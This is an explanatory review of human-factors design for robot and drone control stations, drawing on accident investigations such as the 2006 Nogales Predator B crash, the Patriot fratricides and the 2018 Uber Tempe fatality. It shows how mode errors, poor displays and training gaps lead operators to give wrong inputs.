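# Operator interfaces for supervising autonomous robots: showing system state, preventing wrong inputs and training users

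## What supervising a robot involves

Many robots now control most of their own movement. A self-driving car picks its path through traffic, a large drone holds a set height and course, and a delivery robot navigates a hospital corridor. A person, called the operator, usually remains responsible for each robot and steps in when it runs into something it cannot handle. Some operators ride on board, like the safety driver in a test car. Many sit elsewhere, at a control station, which consists of the displays, controls and software they use to monitor and command the robot. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), a study of where operators look, describes fleets on college campuses and in hospitals and warehouses, where one operator often watches several robots through camera feeds shown side by side on one screen. Some operators watch the feeds continuously, while others wait for an alert.

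### Driving, supervising and assisting

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes a vehicle from a distance, in real time. The German company Vay has run cars this way in Las Vegas. Hans (2025), who works for Vay, classified 183 cases in which a safety driver there stepped in because of the remote driver's performance.

In supervisory control, a person gives a robot instructions instead of steering it continuously. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes a person who gives the robot's computer goals, constraints and plans and receives reports of progress and difficulties, while the robot carries out the task using its own sensors. With large drones, the standard example, the operator enters a route and a height, and the autopilot flies them. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's review of how people fly such aircraft, finds that virtually all of them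 need some on-board automation, which makes the pilot a supervisor rather than a manual controller.

Remote assistance is narrower still: the vehicle drives itself, and a remote person supplies information or advice. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car then sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

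How a wrong input causes harm depends on the arrangement. A remote driver's steering error takes effect in a fraction of a second, whereas a supervisor's wrong waypoint can sit in the drone's memory for an hour before the aircraft gets there. A remote assistant's answer passes through the vehicle's own software first, which should be a safeguard, but in Austin the car had stopped correctly and the assistant's answer set it moving again.

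The boundaries between these kinds of control are less clear than their names suggest. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in its 2023 advice to the British government on remote driving, counts as a driver anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, or who watches the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". On that definition, an operator can be driving without touching the controls. The research company TRL pointed out to the Commission that if a car's only emergency manoeuvre is to stop, advising the car to perform it looks very much like braking. The Commission accepted that the line between advice and control is a matter of fact and degree. Terminology also varies. Sheridan uses "teleoperation" for both direct and supervised control, while Zhou and colleagues use it only for direct control. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, repeats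 the engineering society SAE's reason for avoiding the word, which is that the literature uses it inconsistently.

### What distance takes away and what it adds

A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice building up on the windshield, while a drone operator has to rely on displays. Hobbs notes that even a drone with a camera may give only a narrow "soda straw" view, and mentions an operator who was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was flying upside down. Remote drivers lose similar information. The Law Commission reports that a flat picture makes depth hard to judge, and that a remote driver misses the slight change in the feel of the wheel and brakes that indicates ice or oil. Engineers can restore some of this information with sound, vibration and extra camera views, but richer displays put more load on the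 network and may give the operator more than they can take in.

Distance delays both the operator's commands and the feedback from the robot. According to Hobbs, a command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach a drone from a nearby ground antenna, and the resulting picture takes about as long to come back. In those 200 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. A delay that varies can be worse than a long steady one because the operator cannot learn to allow for it, which is a problem for robotaxi fleets and others that depend on mobile networks. An operator can cope by moving the robot a little and waiting to see the result. Supervisory control is better because the robot's own computer makes the fast corrections, so the human's instructions can arrive late without disrupting them. Sheridan traces the appeal of this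 approach to experiments in the 1960s.

The connection can also fail outright. Hobbs divides a lost link into stages. At first the drone continues with the last command it received while an on-board timer runs. If the timer runs out, the drone begins a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. The operator regains control when the link returns. The voice radio usually runs over the same link, so operators lose contact with air traffic control too. One crew in this situation found that they did not have the controllers' telephone number. A car has fewer options. The Law Commission observes that if it simply brakes while holding its course, it may cross the centre line on a bend and stop in front of oncoming traffic.

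### One mission at a control station

Suppose an operator has to inspect a long pipeline with a drone that flies out of sight. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists the operator's roles in order, following Sheridan: planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. The mission below follows that order and describes the intervention in more detail. Most of the errors in it are real ones that Hobbs and two colleagues collected from drone pilots in focus groups, so they show that an error can happen, but not how often.

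The operator first sets the goal, which consists of a route, heights and a procedure for the aircraft to follow if it loses its radio link. They need to see the terrain and the predicted signal strength along the route, since hills block radio, and the lost-link procedure drawn on the same map. An entry can be wrong from the start, such as a mistyped waypoint, or become wrong during the flight. In one pilot's account, the lost-link procedure was valid at take-off, but nobody updated it. Later in the flight, a lost link would have sent the aircraft through terrain on its way to the next waypoint. Nobody noticed the error until another crew took over.

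The operator then watches the robot, often for hours. The display must show position, height, speed, link strength and what the autopilot is doing. It must also show how each value is changing, because trends are hard to see from numbers alone. One pilot, whose station showed pitch and roll as digits, described writing figures down to keep track of them. Operators enter little at this stage, but on long flights one control station hands over to another, and their settings have to match. During one ground check, the receiving station had its parking brake off and its power at 80 per cent, so the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

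When an alert warns that another aircraft is converging on the drone, the operator has to see what the alert refers to and how urgent it is. Hobbs lists stations on which one tone has several meanings, alarms that have become less effective through repetition, and pop-up windows that can cover critical displays. The operator can easily give the wrong input by acknowledging the alarm as a familiar nuisance and carrying on.

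The operator needs to see the options when deciding what to do, because a bad decision leads to a wrong command even if it is entered correctly. A traffic display may show only the other aircraft, mark the range of safe manoeuvres, or recommend a single one. The operator has little time to choose, as one standard that Hobbs cites uses a margin of about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The link may also drop at any moment, so the operator has to treat each command as possibly the last for a while. If the link drops after a command to turn briefly towards high ground, the operator may be unable to turn the aircraft back.

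The station should also show clearly what will happen if the operator does nothing. On a ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a system at level five waits for approval before it acts, while one at level six acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Both might show much the same message, even though only the level-six system would act without a response.

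Before sending a command to climb, the operator needs to see which aircraft the console controls, what state its autopilot is in, and the new height. The physical layout of the controls also matters. One pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, shut down the engine by mistake because the two switches were next to each other. Long sequences of steps create more chances for error. Air traffic controllers routinely ask pilots to make their aircraft stand out on radar, which took the pilot of NASA's Ikhana drone seven steps with a trackball and menus, compared with one step in a crewed aircraft.

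The last step is to confirm the effect. The display has to show separately whether the command has been sent, whether the aircraft has received it, and whether the aircraft is carrying it out. A pilot with a stuck throttle noticed the fault only when the drone was 300 feet past the height at which it should have levelled off, because delay had made the first part of the overshoot look normal. While waiting, an operator may send a command twice or try to correct a response that is just late. Anything they enter while the link is down can also cause a sudden change when it returns.

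### Words for what goes wrong

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* restates Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. The pipeline operator perceives a symbol on the traffic display, understands that it is an aircraft on a converging course, and predicts that the two will be too close in half a minute. The pilot with the stuck throttle failed at the first level because there was nothing to hear or feel.

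A mode is a state of the system that determines what a control or command does. For example, letting go of the stick makes a small drone hover in place in one mode but leaves it to drift with the wind in another. A mode error is an input that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one, as when the operator lets go of the stick to stop the drone and it drifts into a tree. An early account of such errors, the psychologist Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), describes an experimental text editor in which typing "edit" as text while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage.

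Norman defines a slip as an action that is not what the person intended. The pilot who reached for the gear and shut down the engine made a slip. A mistake is an error in the intention itself. An operator who misjudges the wind and deliberately sends a drone on a route it has too little battery to finish has made a mistake, even if they entered the route correctly. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* makes the same distinction, describing a slip as a departure from the current intention and a mistake as a departure from a suitable path to the goal. The outcome alone does not show which kind of error occurred. The remote assistant in Austin may have misread the bus or may have pressed the wrong answer, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not establish which.

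Mode errors are hard to classify as either slips or mistakes. Norman counts them as slips, but the operator does exactly what they meant to do, in a situation they have misread. An "Are you sure?" prompt may therefore catch an accidental press of the wrong switch, but it is much less likely to catch a mode error, because the operator already believes the action is right.

Parasuraman and Riley introduced the term misuse for relying on automation too much. Disuse is rejecting automation when it is right. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of disuse is an operator taking over a delivery robot to steer it around an obstacle that it was already passing safely. Real cases can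 be harder to judge. One of Hobbs's pilots had a drone that kept turning for home during brief breaks in the link, burning fuel, so the pilot set the lost-link timer to just short of the length of the whole mission. This stopped the unwanted returns, but it would also have delayed the lost-link procedure in a genuine loss.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability in a given situation. A well-calibrated operator lets a robot cross an empty courtyard unwatched but watches it at the kerb where it has tipped over before. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, since an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. They also point out that trust can be too coarse, as when someone trusts the whole robot although only some of its functions are reliable.

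### What to show, what to block, what to teach

Anyone who builds or runs a control station has to decide what it should show, what it should block, and what operators should learn beforehand, including what the automation cannot do. Part of the first decision is transparency, the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Blocking can be done with an interlock, for example, which prevents an action until stated conditions are met. These decisions involve trade-offs, since every added display takes attention from the others, and a block that stops a slip may also stop the right command in an emergency. Training has to make up for whatever the station neither shows nor prevents.

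Accident rates can show that a system has a problem, but not which part of it to fix. According to Hobbs, the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flying hours in 2015, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes the drones' poorer record partly to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and partly to designers who gave too little thought to the operator.

Separating those causes requires other evidence. Accident investigators can reconstruct what a screen showed and which switch someone pressed, but they seldom study the many flights on which the same screen did no harm. Psychological theory predicts where people will err, but usually not how often. Experimenters can change one display or one lesson and hold the rest constant, typically in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Records from fleets in service, like Hans's 183 interventions, come from real streets,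 but the company that runs the fleet decides what goes into them. Surveys record beliefs about automation that vehicle logs don't, though what people say may differ from what they do at the controls. Engineers and regulators also analyse systems and set rules before anyone uses the systems, when faults cost least to find but the least is known about how operators will behave.

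## Accident reports: wrong inputs at drone control stations

Early on 25 April 2006, a pilot at an Army airfield in Arizona unknowingly cut off the fuel to a drone's engine. The drone, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. It glided down in the dark and crashed about ten nautical miles from Nogales airport, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt. *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that this was the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the NTSB investigated.

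### One lever with two jobs

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second and fly from there. Both had the same set of levers, but what the levers did depended on the console's job. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, sets out the two meanings of the one that mattered, the condition lever:

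| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve to the engine | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris at its current setting |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. This position was neutral for the camera but meant shutdown for the engine, so a pilot who transferred control without moving the lever would normally stop the engine. To prevent this, the checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before the transfer.

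The accident pilot took over at 3 a.m. for a two-hour shift. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, records that the pilot checked on the second console that the ignition was on and the stability system was working. He didn't use the checklist or match the levers, and he later told investigators he had been in a hurry. When he transferred control, the fuel valve closed.

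This was an unusual mode error because nobody moved the lever. It was set correctly for the camera, but the same setting became a command to the engine when the console's function changed.

### Why the pilot could not diagnose the failure

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The first console's main display normally showed engine data, which turned red when a value fell below its normal range. Camera operators don't use engine data, so the second console's main display usually left it out, and it was missing after the transfer. A lower screen showed the data along with a lot of other information, including several highlighted warnings in no order of urgency.

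The station also used the same warning tone for every fault. The avionics technician heard it and thought the drone had lost its satellite link. That was a reasonable guess, since a Predator B switches that link off when it runs on battery power, but this one was on battery power because its engine had stopped.

The pilot also found it hard to tell whether the backup console had frozen like the first. The station displayed no message when a console locked up, so pilots had to infer it from numbers that stopped updating. Before take-off, Werfelman reports, the technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles to get a working link, because the agency had bought very few spare parts. The NTSB warned that a swap like this may simply move the fault to the backup console, but the recorded data showed that the backup was working in this case. The Board concluded that the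 pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong.

Instead he shut down the ground data terminal, the station's radio link to the drone, to trigger the aircraft's lost-link procedure. The drone should then have climbed to 15,000 feet and waited for the link to return. It did turn onto its programmed route, but it could not climb without an engine, and it sank until the terrain cut it off from the antenna. The drone also had an automatic engine-restart system. Carrigan, Long and colleagues point out in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that this system needed the satellite link, which the drone had dropped to save its battery after the engine failed, so the system could not restart the engine.

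The pilot had phoned his former instructor, who arrived from a building across the ramp soon after the terminal shut down. The instructor saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the drone was too low to reach by radio.

### A flight path that few people knew

The programmed lost-link route at Nogales, called a profile, was a loop flown at set heights. If the link never came back, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route, because it could not land at the end. A contractor had drawn up several such profiles. The NTSB found that the routes were not chosen by a standard, safety-based method and that too little had been done to keep them away from towns and valuable property.

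Pilots did not know which way the drone would first fly after losing its link, or what a wrong height setting could do. One pilot entered a height that suited the take-off area and did not change it when the drone flew on to an area that required a higher one. The pilot did not understand that the drone might descend out of its approved airspace if it lost its link. A low setting also reduces the chance of recovery, because a lower drone stays in view of the antenna for less time. Investigators found this error, which is much like the outdated lost-link procedure that one of Hobbs's pilots described.

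Air traffic controllers were also mistaken about where the drone would fly. They expected it to follow the course it had taken after earlier lost links, at 15,000 feet, because the border agency had revised its profiles without telling them. The drone's transponder, which reports its height to radar, had shut off when the engine stopped. The pilot did not tell the controllers that the aircraft had dropped below the 14,000-foot floor of its reserved airspace, and neither side declared an emergency. Werfelman reports that the controller blocked the airspace from the ground to 15,000 feet when telling the pilot that radar contact was lost, but the controller said the pilot did not know where the drone was.

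### The same lever in other accidents

In July 2004, 21 months before Nogales, a Coast Guard crew had the same problem while flying an Altair, a drone very similar to the Predator B and from the same manufacturer. When the crew switched operating positions, the switch cut off the fuel and stopped the engine. They managed to restart it. The NTSB mentions the event only in a footnote, but it is important because it shows that the problem was not limited to one crew or agency.

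The Air Force flies the Predator B as the MQ-9A. One crashed into the Indian Ocean on 4 April 2012, minutes after taking off from the Seychelles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the operator had moved the condition lever to the fuel shutoff position, and the crew then failed to lower the landing gear for a forced landing. The loss exceeded $8.9 million.

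Another MQ-9A took off from Syracuse, New York, on 25 June 2020. At about 150 feet the pilot reached for the flap lever and pulled the fuel lever instead. The aircraft hit the ground 21 seconds later, at a cost of about $6.1 million. Air Force investigators considered the pilot's actions and the levers' spacing, markings, colours and guarding. Ranked warnings and a distinctive engine-failure tone might have saved the aircraft at Nogales, where there was time to restart the engine. At Syracuse there was very little time for a warning to help, so any protection had to work before the pilot moved the lever.

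Operators can also give wrong inputs because a lever is misconfigured. *Human Error Doomed Reaper*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a crash in which an MQ-9 pilot adjusted a misconfigured throttle to change height. The throttle commanded reverse thrust, the aircraft stalled, and the Air Force lost about $9.6 million of equipment.

These accidents involved different errors, so one bad lever doesn't explain them all. The Syracuse pilot grabbed the wrong control, while at Nogales nobody touched the control, which was in the wrong position for its new job. A guard over the fuel lever might have prevented the Syracuse error but would not have helped at Nogales. After Nogales, General Atomics' control station was due to get a change that would block a transfer while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. That might have prevented the Nogales error, but it would not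 have stopped the Syracuse pilot from grabbing the wrong control.

### Wheels, flaps and wartime cockpits

Pilots confused controls long before there were drones. In 1943 the US Army asked a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) reports that he found the two controls were side by side and, in most cases, were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked in quite different ways, and copilots did not make the mistake.

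The remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. According to Roscoe, pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground, and the shaped handles became standard worldwide after the war. The Association for Psychological Science gives the same account of identical adjacent switches on the B-17. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gives no counts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the comparison with the C-47 provides evidence that a report on one crash cannot, even if the aircraft differed in other ways.

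Paul Fitts and Richard Jones took a more systematic approach in 1947, collecting 460 accounts of errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. Their companion report on instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), explains that they asked each pilot, in an interview or in writing, to describe an error in detail. According to a newspaper story of the period, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, half of the control errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustments that were too large, too small or too slow, and about as many were due to forgetting. Confusing flaps with wheels accounted for one error in eight.

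These numbers describe the mix of errors that pilots reported. They don't give the number of errors per flight, and pilots presumably remember dramatic errors better than dull ones. Fitts (1949) himself, in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, presents the method as a way to find and define problems, as distinct from a controlled experiment. The reports do show that the errors were widespread. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) quotes the conclusion that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making them, which makes it hard to blame the errors on a few bad pilots.

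Some of the remedies proposed in 1947 also apply to the drone crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947), then called *Air Force*, listed several in an account of the study. One was to move the buttons that feather each propeller further apart, so that a pilot would not press the wrong one. Another was research into flap and landing-gear controls that would work in different ways. A third was to put a warning light inside each feathering button, to come on when an engine lost torque with its throttle forward. A similar light on the Predator's condition lever would have directed the pilot at Nogales to the right control, whatever else was on his screens.

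Fitts's 1949 review also compares the control features at issue at Syracuse. Colour works only if the pilot looks at the control and there is enough light to see it. Size is a weaker cue than shape, because people can tell apart many more shapes than sizes by touch. Jenkins identified eleven knob shapes that people recognised with almost no errors, even when they wore gloves and held the knob for only a second or so. Cubes mounted at different angles were easy to confuse. A pilot who has just taken off is watching the flight display and reaches for the flaps by feel, so a distinctively shaped handle is likely to help more than a painted one.

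Shaped controls would not have helped at Nogales. Another experiment in Fitts's review, by Weitz, found that shaped knobs reduce confusion when an operator moves between layouts, and that it helps if corresponding controls keep the same knob. The Predator's consoles did the opposite, giving the same handle in the same place two unrelated jobs. A pilot could identify the handle correctly by touch and still be wrong about what it did.

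The wartime findings come from crewed aircraft, but there is some evidence that they apply to other machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the original questions and categories to people driving cars and using computers. The categories for control errors fit fairly well, but those for misread instruments fit less well.

### Skipped checklist or badly designed lever

The NTSB identified the probable cause of the Nogales crash as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. It listed the repeated lock-ups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and the agency's weak supervision as factors, but it did not list the lever's double function as a cause or a factor.

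There is a good case for this reading, because a qualified crew that followed the procedure would have made the transfer safely. The checklist was at the console, and following it would have kept the engine running. The agency's procedures also called for the technician to act as co-pilot during a transfer, but the pilot did not ask him to. The pilot was not fully qualified. He had 27 hours on the Predator B, and Carrigan and colleagues report that he had not completed 5 of the 32 required training events. The agency had let him fly on a verbal approval that required an instructor in the room.

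Carrigan and colleagues look for the conditions that made the pilot's omissions likely and their consequences serious. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, on which pilots could transfer control without matching the condition levers. The Predator B programme had no simulator, so pilots could not rehearse a lock-up, even though the two consoles locked up 16 times in five months. The usual response was to switch consoles. Carrigan and colleagues list the lever's design among the preconditions for the accident and argue for a warning and a lockout, because even trained people make mistakes.

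Both readings are correct, because changing either the pilot's conduct or the lever would have prevented the crash, but they explain different things. The skipped checklist explains why the engine stopped that night. The design explains why skipping one step was enough to stop it, and why the pilot then couldn't see what he had done. The design reading seems stronger for anyone deciding what to change, mainly because this pilot's patchy training cannot account for the Coast Guard shutdown. In the wartime accounts, skilled and experienced pilots made such mistakes too. Training still matters, because a pilot who had practised the failure might well have restarted the engine.

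Investigators established from the recorded data that the condition lever was in the cut-off position at the moment of transfer and that the second console was responding. They were much less certain about what the pilot was thinking, because nobody recorded the conversations in the control station or the telephone calls after radar contact was lost. The NTSB had to rely on interviews and complained that the missing recordings of the calls had hampered its work. No one ever found the cause of the lock-ups.

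It is harder still to estimate how often pilots forgot the lever. The logbook recorded lock-ups, but crews also cleared them by switching the system off and on. Neither the NTSB nor Carrigan and colleagues say how many times a pilot transferred control in flight, so two engine shutdowns could mean that pilots forgot the lever rarely or often. It is also uncertain whether the missing instructor would have made a difference. Carrigan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that he would have prevented the crash or saved the aircraft, because he spotted the wrong setting almost at once. However, he walked in knowing that something had gone wrong, which made the setting easier to notice than it would have been before a transfer that seemed routine.

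The purpose of an investigation affects its findings too. The Air Force convened its Seychelles board as a legal investigation, partly to preserve evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. The board's president found clear and convincing evidence of two causes, both things the crew did or failed to do. He applied a lower standard of proof when he named the operator's limited recent experience of launches as a contributing factor. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* attributed the January 2023 loss of a $16.1 million aircraft at Victorville, California, to pilot error that led to the operator losing the connection. The label "pilot error" identifies who acted but gives little information about what the control station showed or allowed, so counting crashes with that label is a poor way to measure how much the design of control stations contributes.

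After the Nogales crash, the NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency, which went further than its statement of cause. The Board first asked the agency to have General Atomics modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns, and then asked for clear visual and audible warnings of critical faults, in order of urgency. It also called for lost-link routes that end in a safe place to crash, pilots who know what the aircraft will do on those routes, proof that pilots could carry out emergency procedures, and a backup pilot or equivalent within reach during every flight. The Board could not judge whether the proposed block on mismatched transfers worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had still not released the design details when it wrote in October 2007, eighteen months after the crash.

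## Accident reports: operators who did not know what the automation was doing

The pilot at Nogales knew that something was wrong but could not find out what. In five other accidents, the operators were wrong about what the automation was doing, or did not know, and they found out too late to prevent the harm.

### A friendly aircraft with a missile's label

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software sorts each track into a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. The crew in the control station are supposed to add information from other sources. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

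During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, and both men aboard died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed that they were the target. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their procedures.

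Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's coded challenge and identified the aircraft as friendly, but it had failed, probably because it lost power. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles loosely; the official phrase, quoted by The Register (2004), was "wide classification criteria". FlightGlobal adds that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", which here refers to its communications equipment and means that it was working alone. The battery's crew therefore saw the aircraft labelled as a missile, received no reply from it, and had little outside information to check the label against.

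After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Crews left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the second accident. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F-18 and killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. In either case, the director made a mode error while giving a spoken order to people at other consoles.

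The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, and a battery could be "very much alone". The Board also criticised the Patriot's displays, software and operating protocol as a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe the screens, so it offers little guidance for interface design.

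Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, puts more weight on training and on how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance advised against using the mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley says the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare crews to oversee it. He had warned of this in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right, but the Board independently came to a similar view of the training.

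The Board's remedy was more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. This is hard to achieve because, as Hawley accepts, a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly. He also complains that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the engagement. Putting the launchers on standby was one such chance, but a crude one, because the same action both prepared the battery and released it to fire.

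### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. A safety operator sat alone behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video from an inward-facing camera.

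| Seconds before impact | The driving software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
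| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; starts a one-second hold on braking, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the hold, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

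The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators regularly encountered them and practised for them in training.

Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no signal that the hold had begun. When the hold ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. By the time the Tempe operator could hear the alert, it was too late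 for any human reaction to help.

The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but it displayed no alert or request for action in the moments before the crash. Even an operator watching it closely would have had no warning that the software was having trouble processing an object ahead. The operator had to see the hazard through the windscreen, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding.

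The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also unavailable that night. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With the emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

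The other missing protection was a second person. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, reasoning that a new tablet had made logging simple. The change let it run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made logging easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and had nobody beside her who might see a hazard or remind her of her job.

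### Cutting the engine of a flying drone

On 13 June 2018, a British Army crew training at West Wales Airport had an accident with a Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands automatically. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues draw lessons from the accident for ships controlled from shore. They rely on the Defence Safety Authority's official inquiry and on discussions with four specialists.

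The drone, WK050, touched down in a crosswind, but its landing system did not sense the ground. As designed, the system abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The main flight display showed an alert about this, along with the drone's flight mode, height and climb rate, but nobody in the control station noticed.

The crew were watching video from the drone's camera. The second pilot had turned the camera to face backwards, a standard step that protects the lens from debris, and it now showed grass. The crew had several reasons to think the drone had landed and run off the runway. Air traffic control had reported a touchdown, and the grass looked stationary on the screen. Drones had drifted off the centreline at this airport before, so the drift did not seem strange. The crew knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows down much faster on grass than on tarmac, so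 they thought they had to cut the engine quickly.

The drone abandoned the landing by itself. Four seconds later, the first pilot pressed the button to abort the landing, which had no effect because the drone was already doing so. Two seconds after that, he cut the engine. The drone fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) places the crash near a school.

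Lynch and colleagues classify the engine cut as a mode error because stopping the engine would have been reasonable if the drone had been sliding across grass. The inquiry named the engine cut as the cause, the crew's loss of situation awareness as a causal factor, and the display as a contributory factor. The alert was visually weak, and Lynch and colleagues suggest adding a sound. They also suggest either switching the video off during landing or training pilots in when to use it, because the designers intended the camera for reconnaissance, not for judging a landing.

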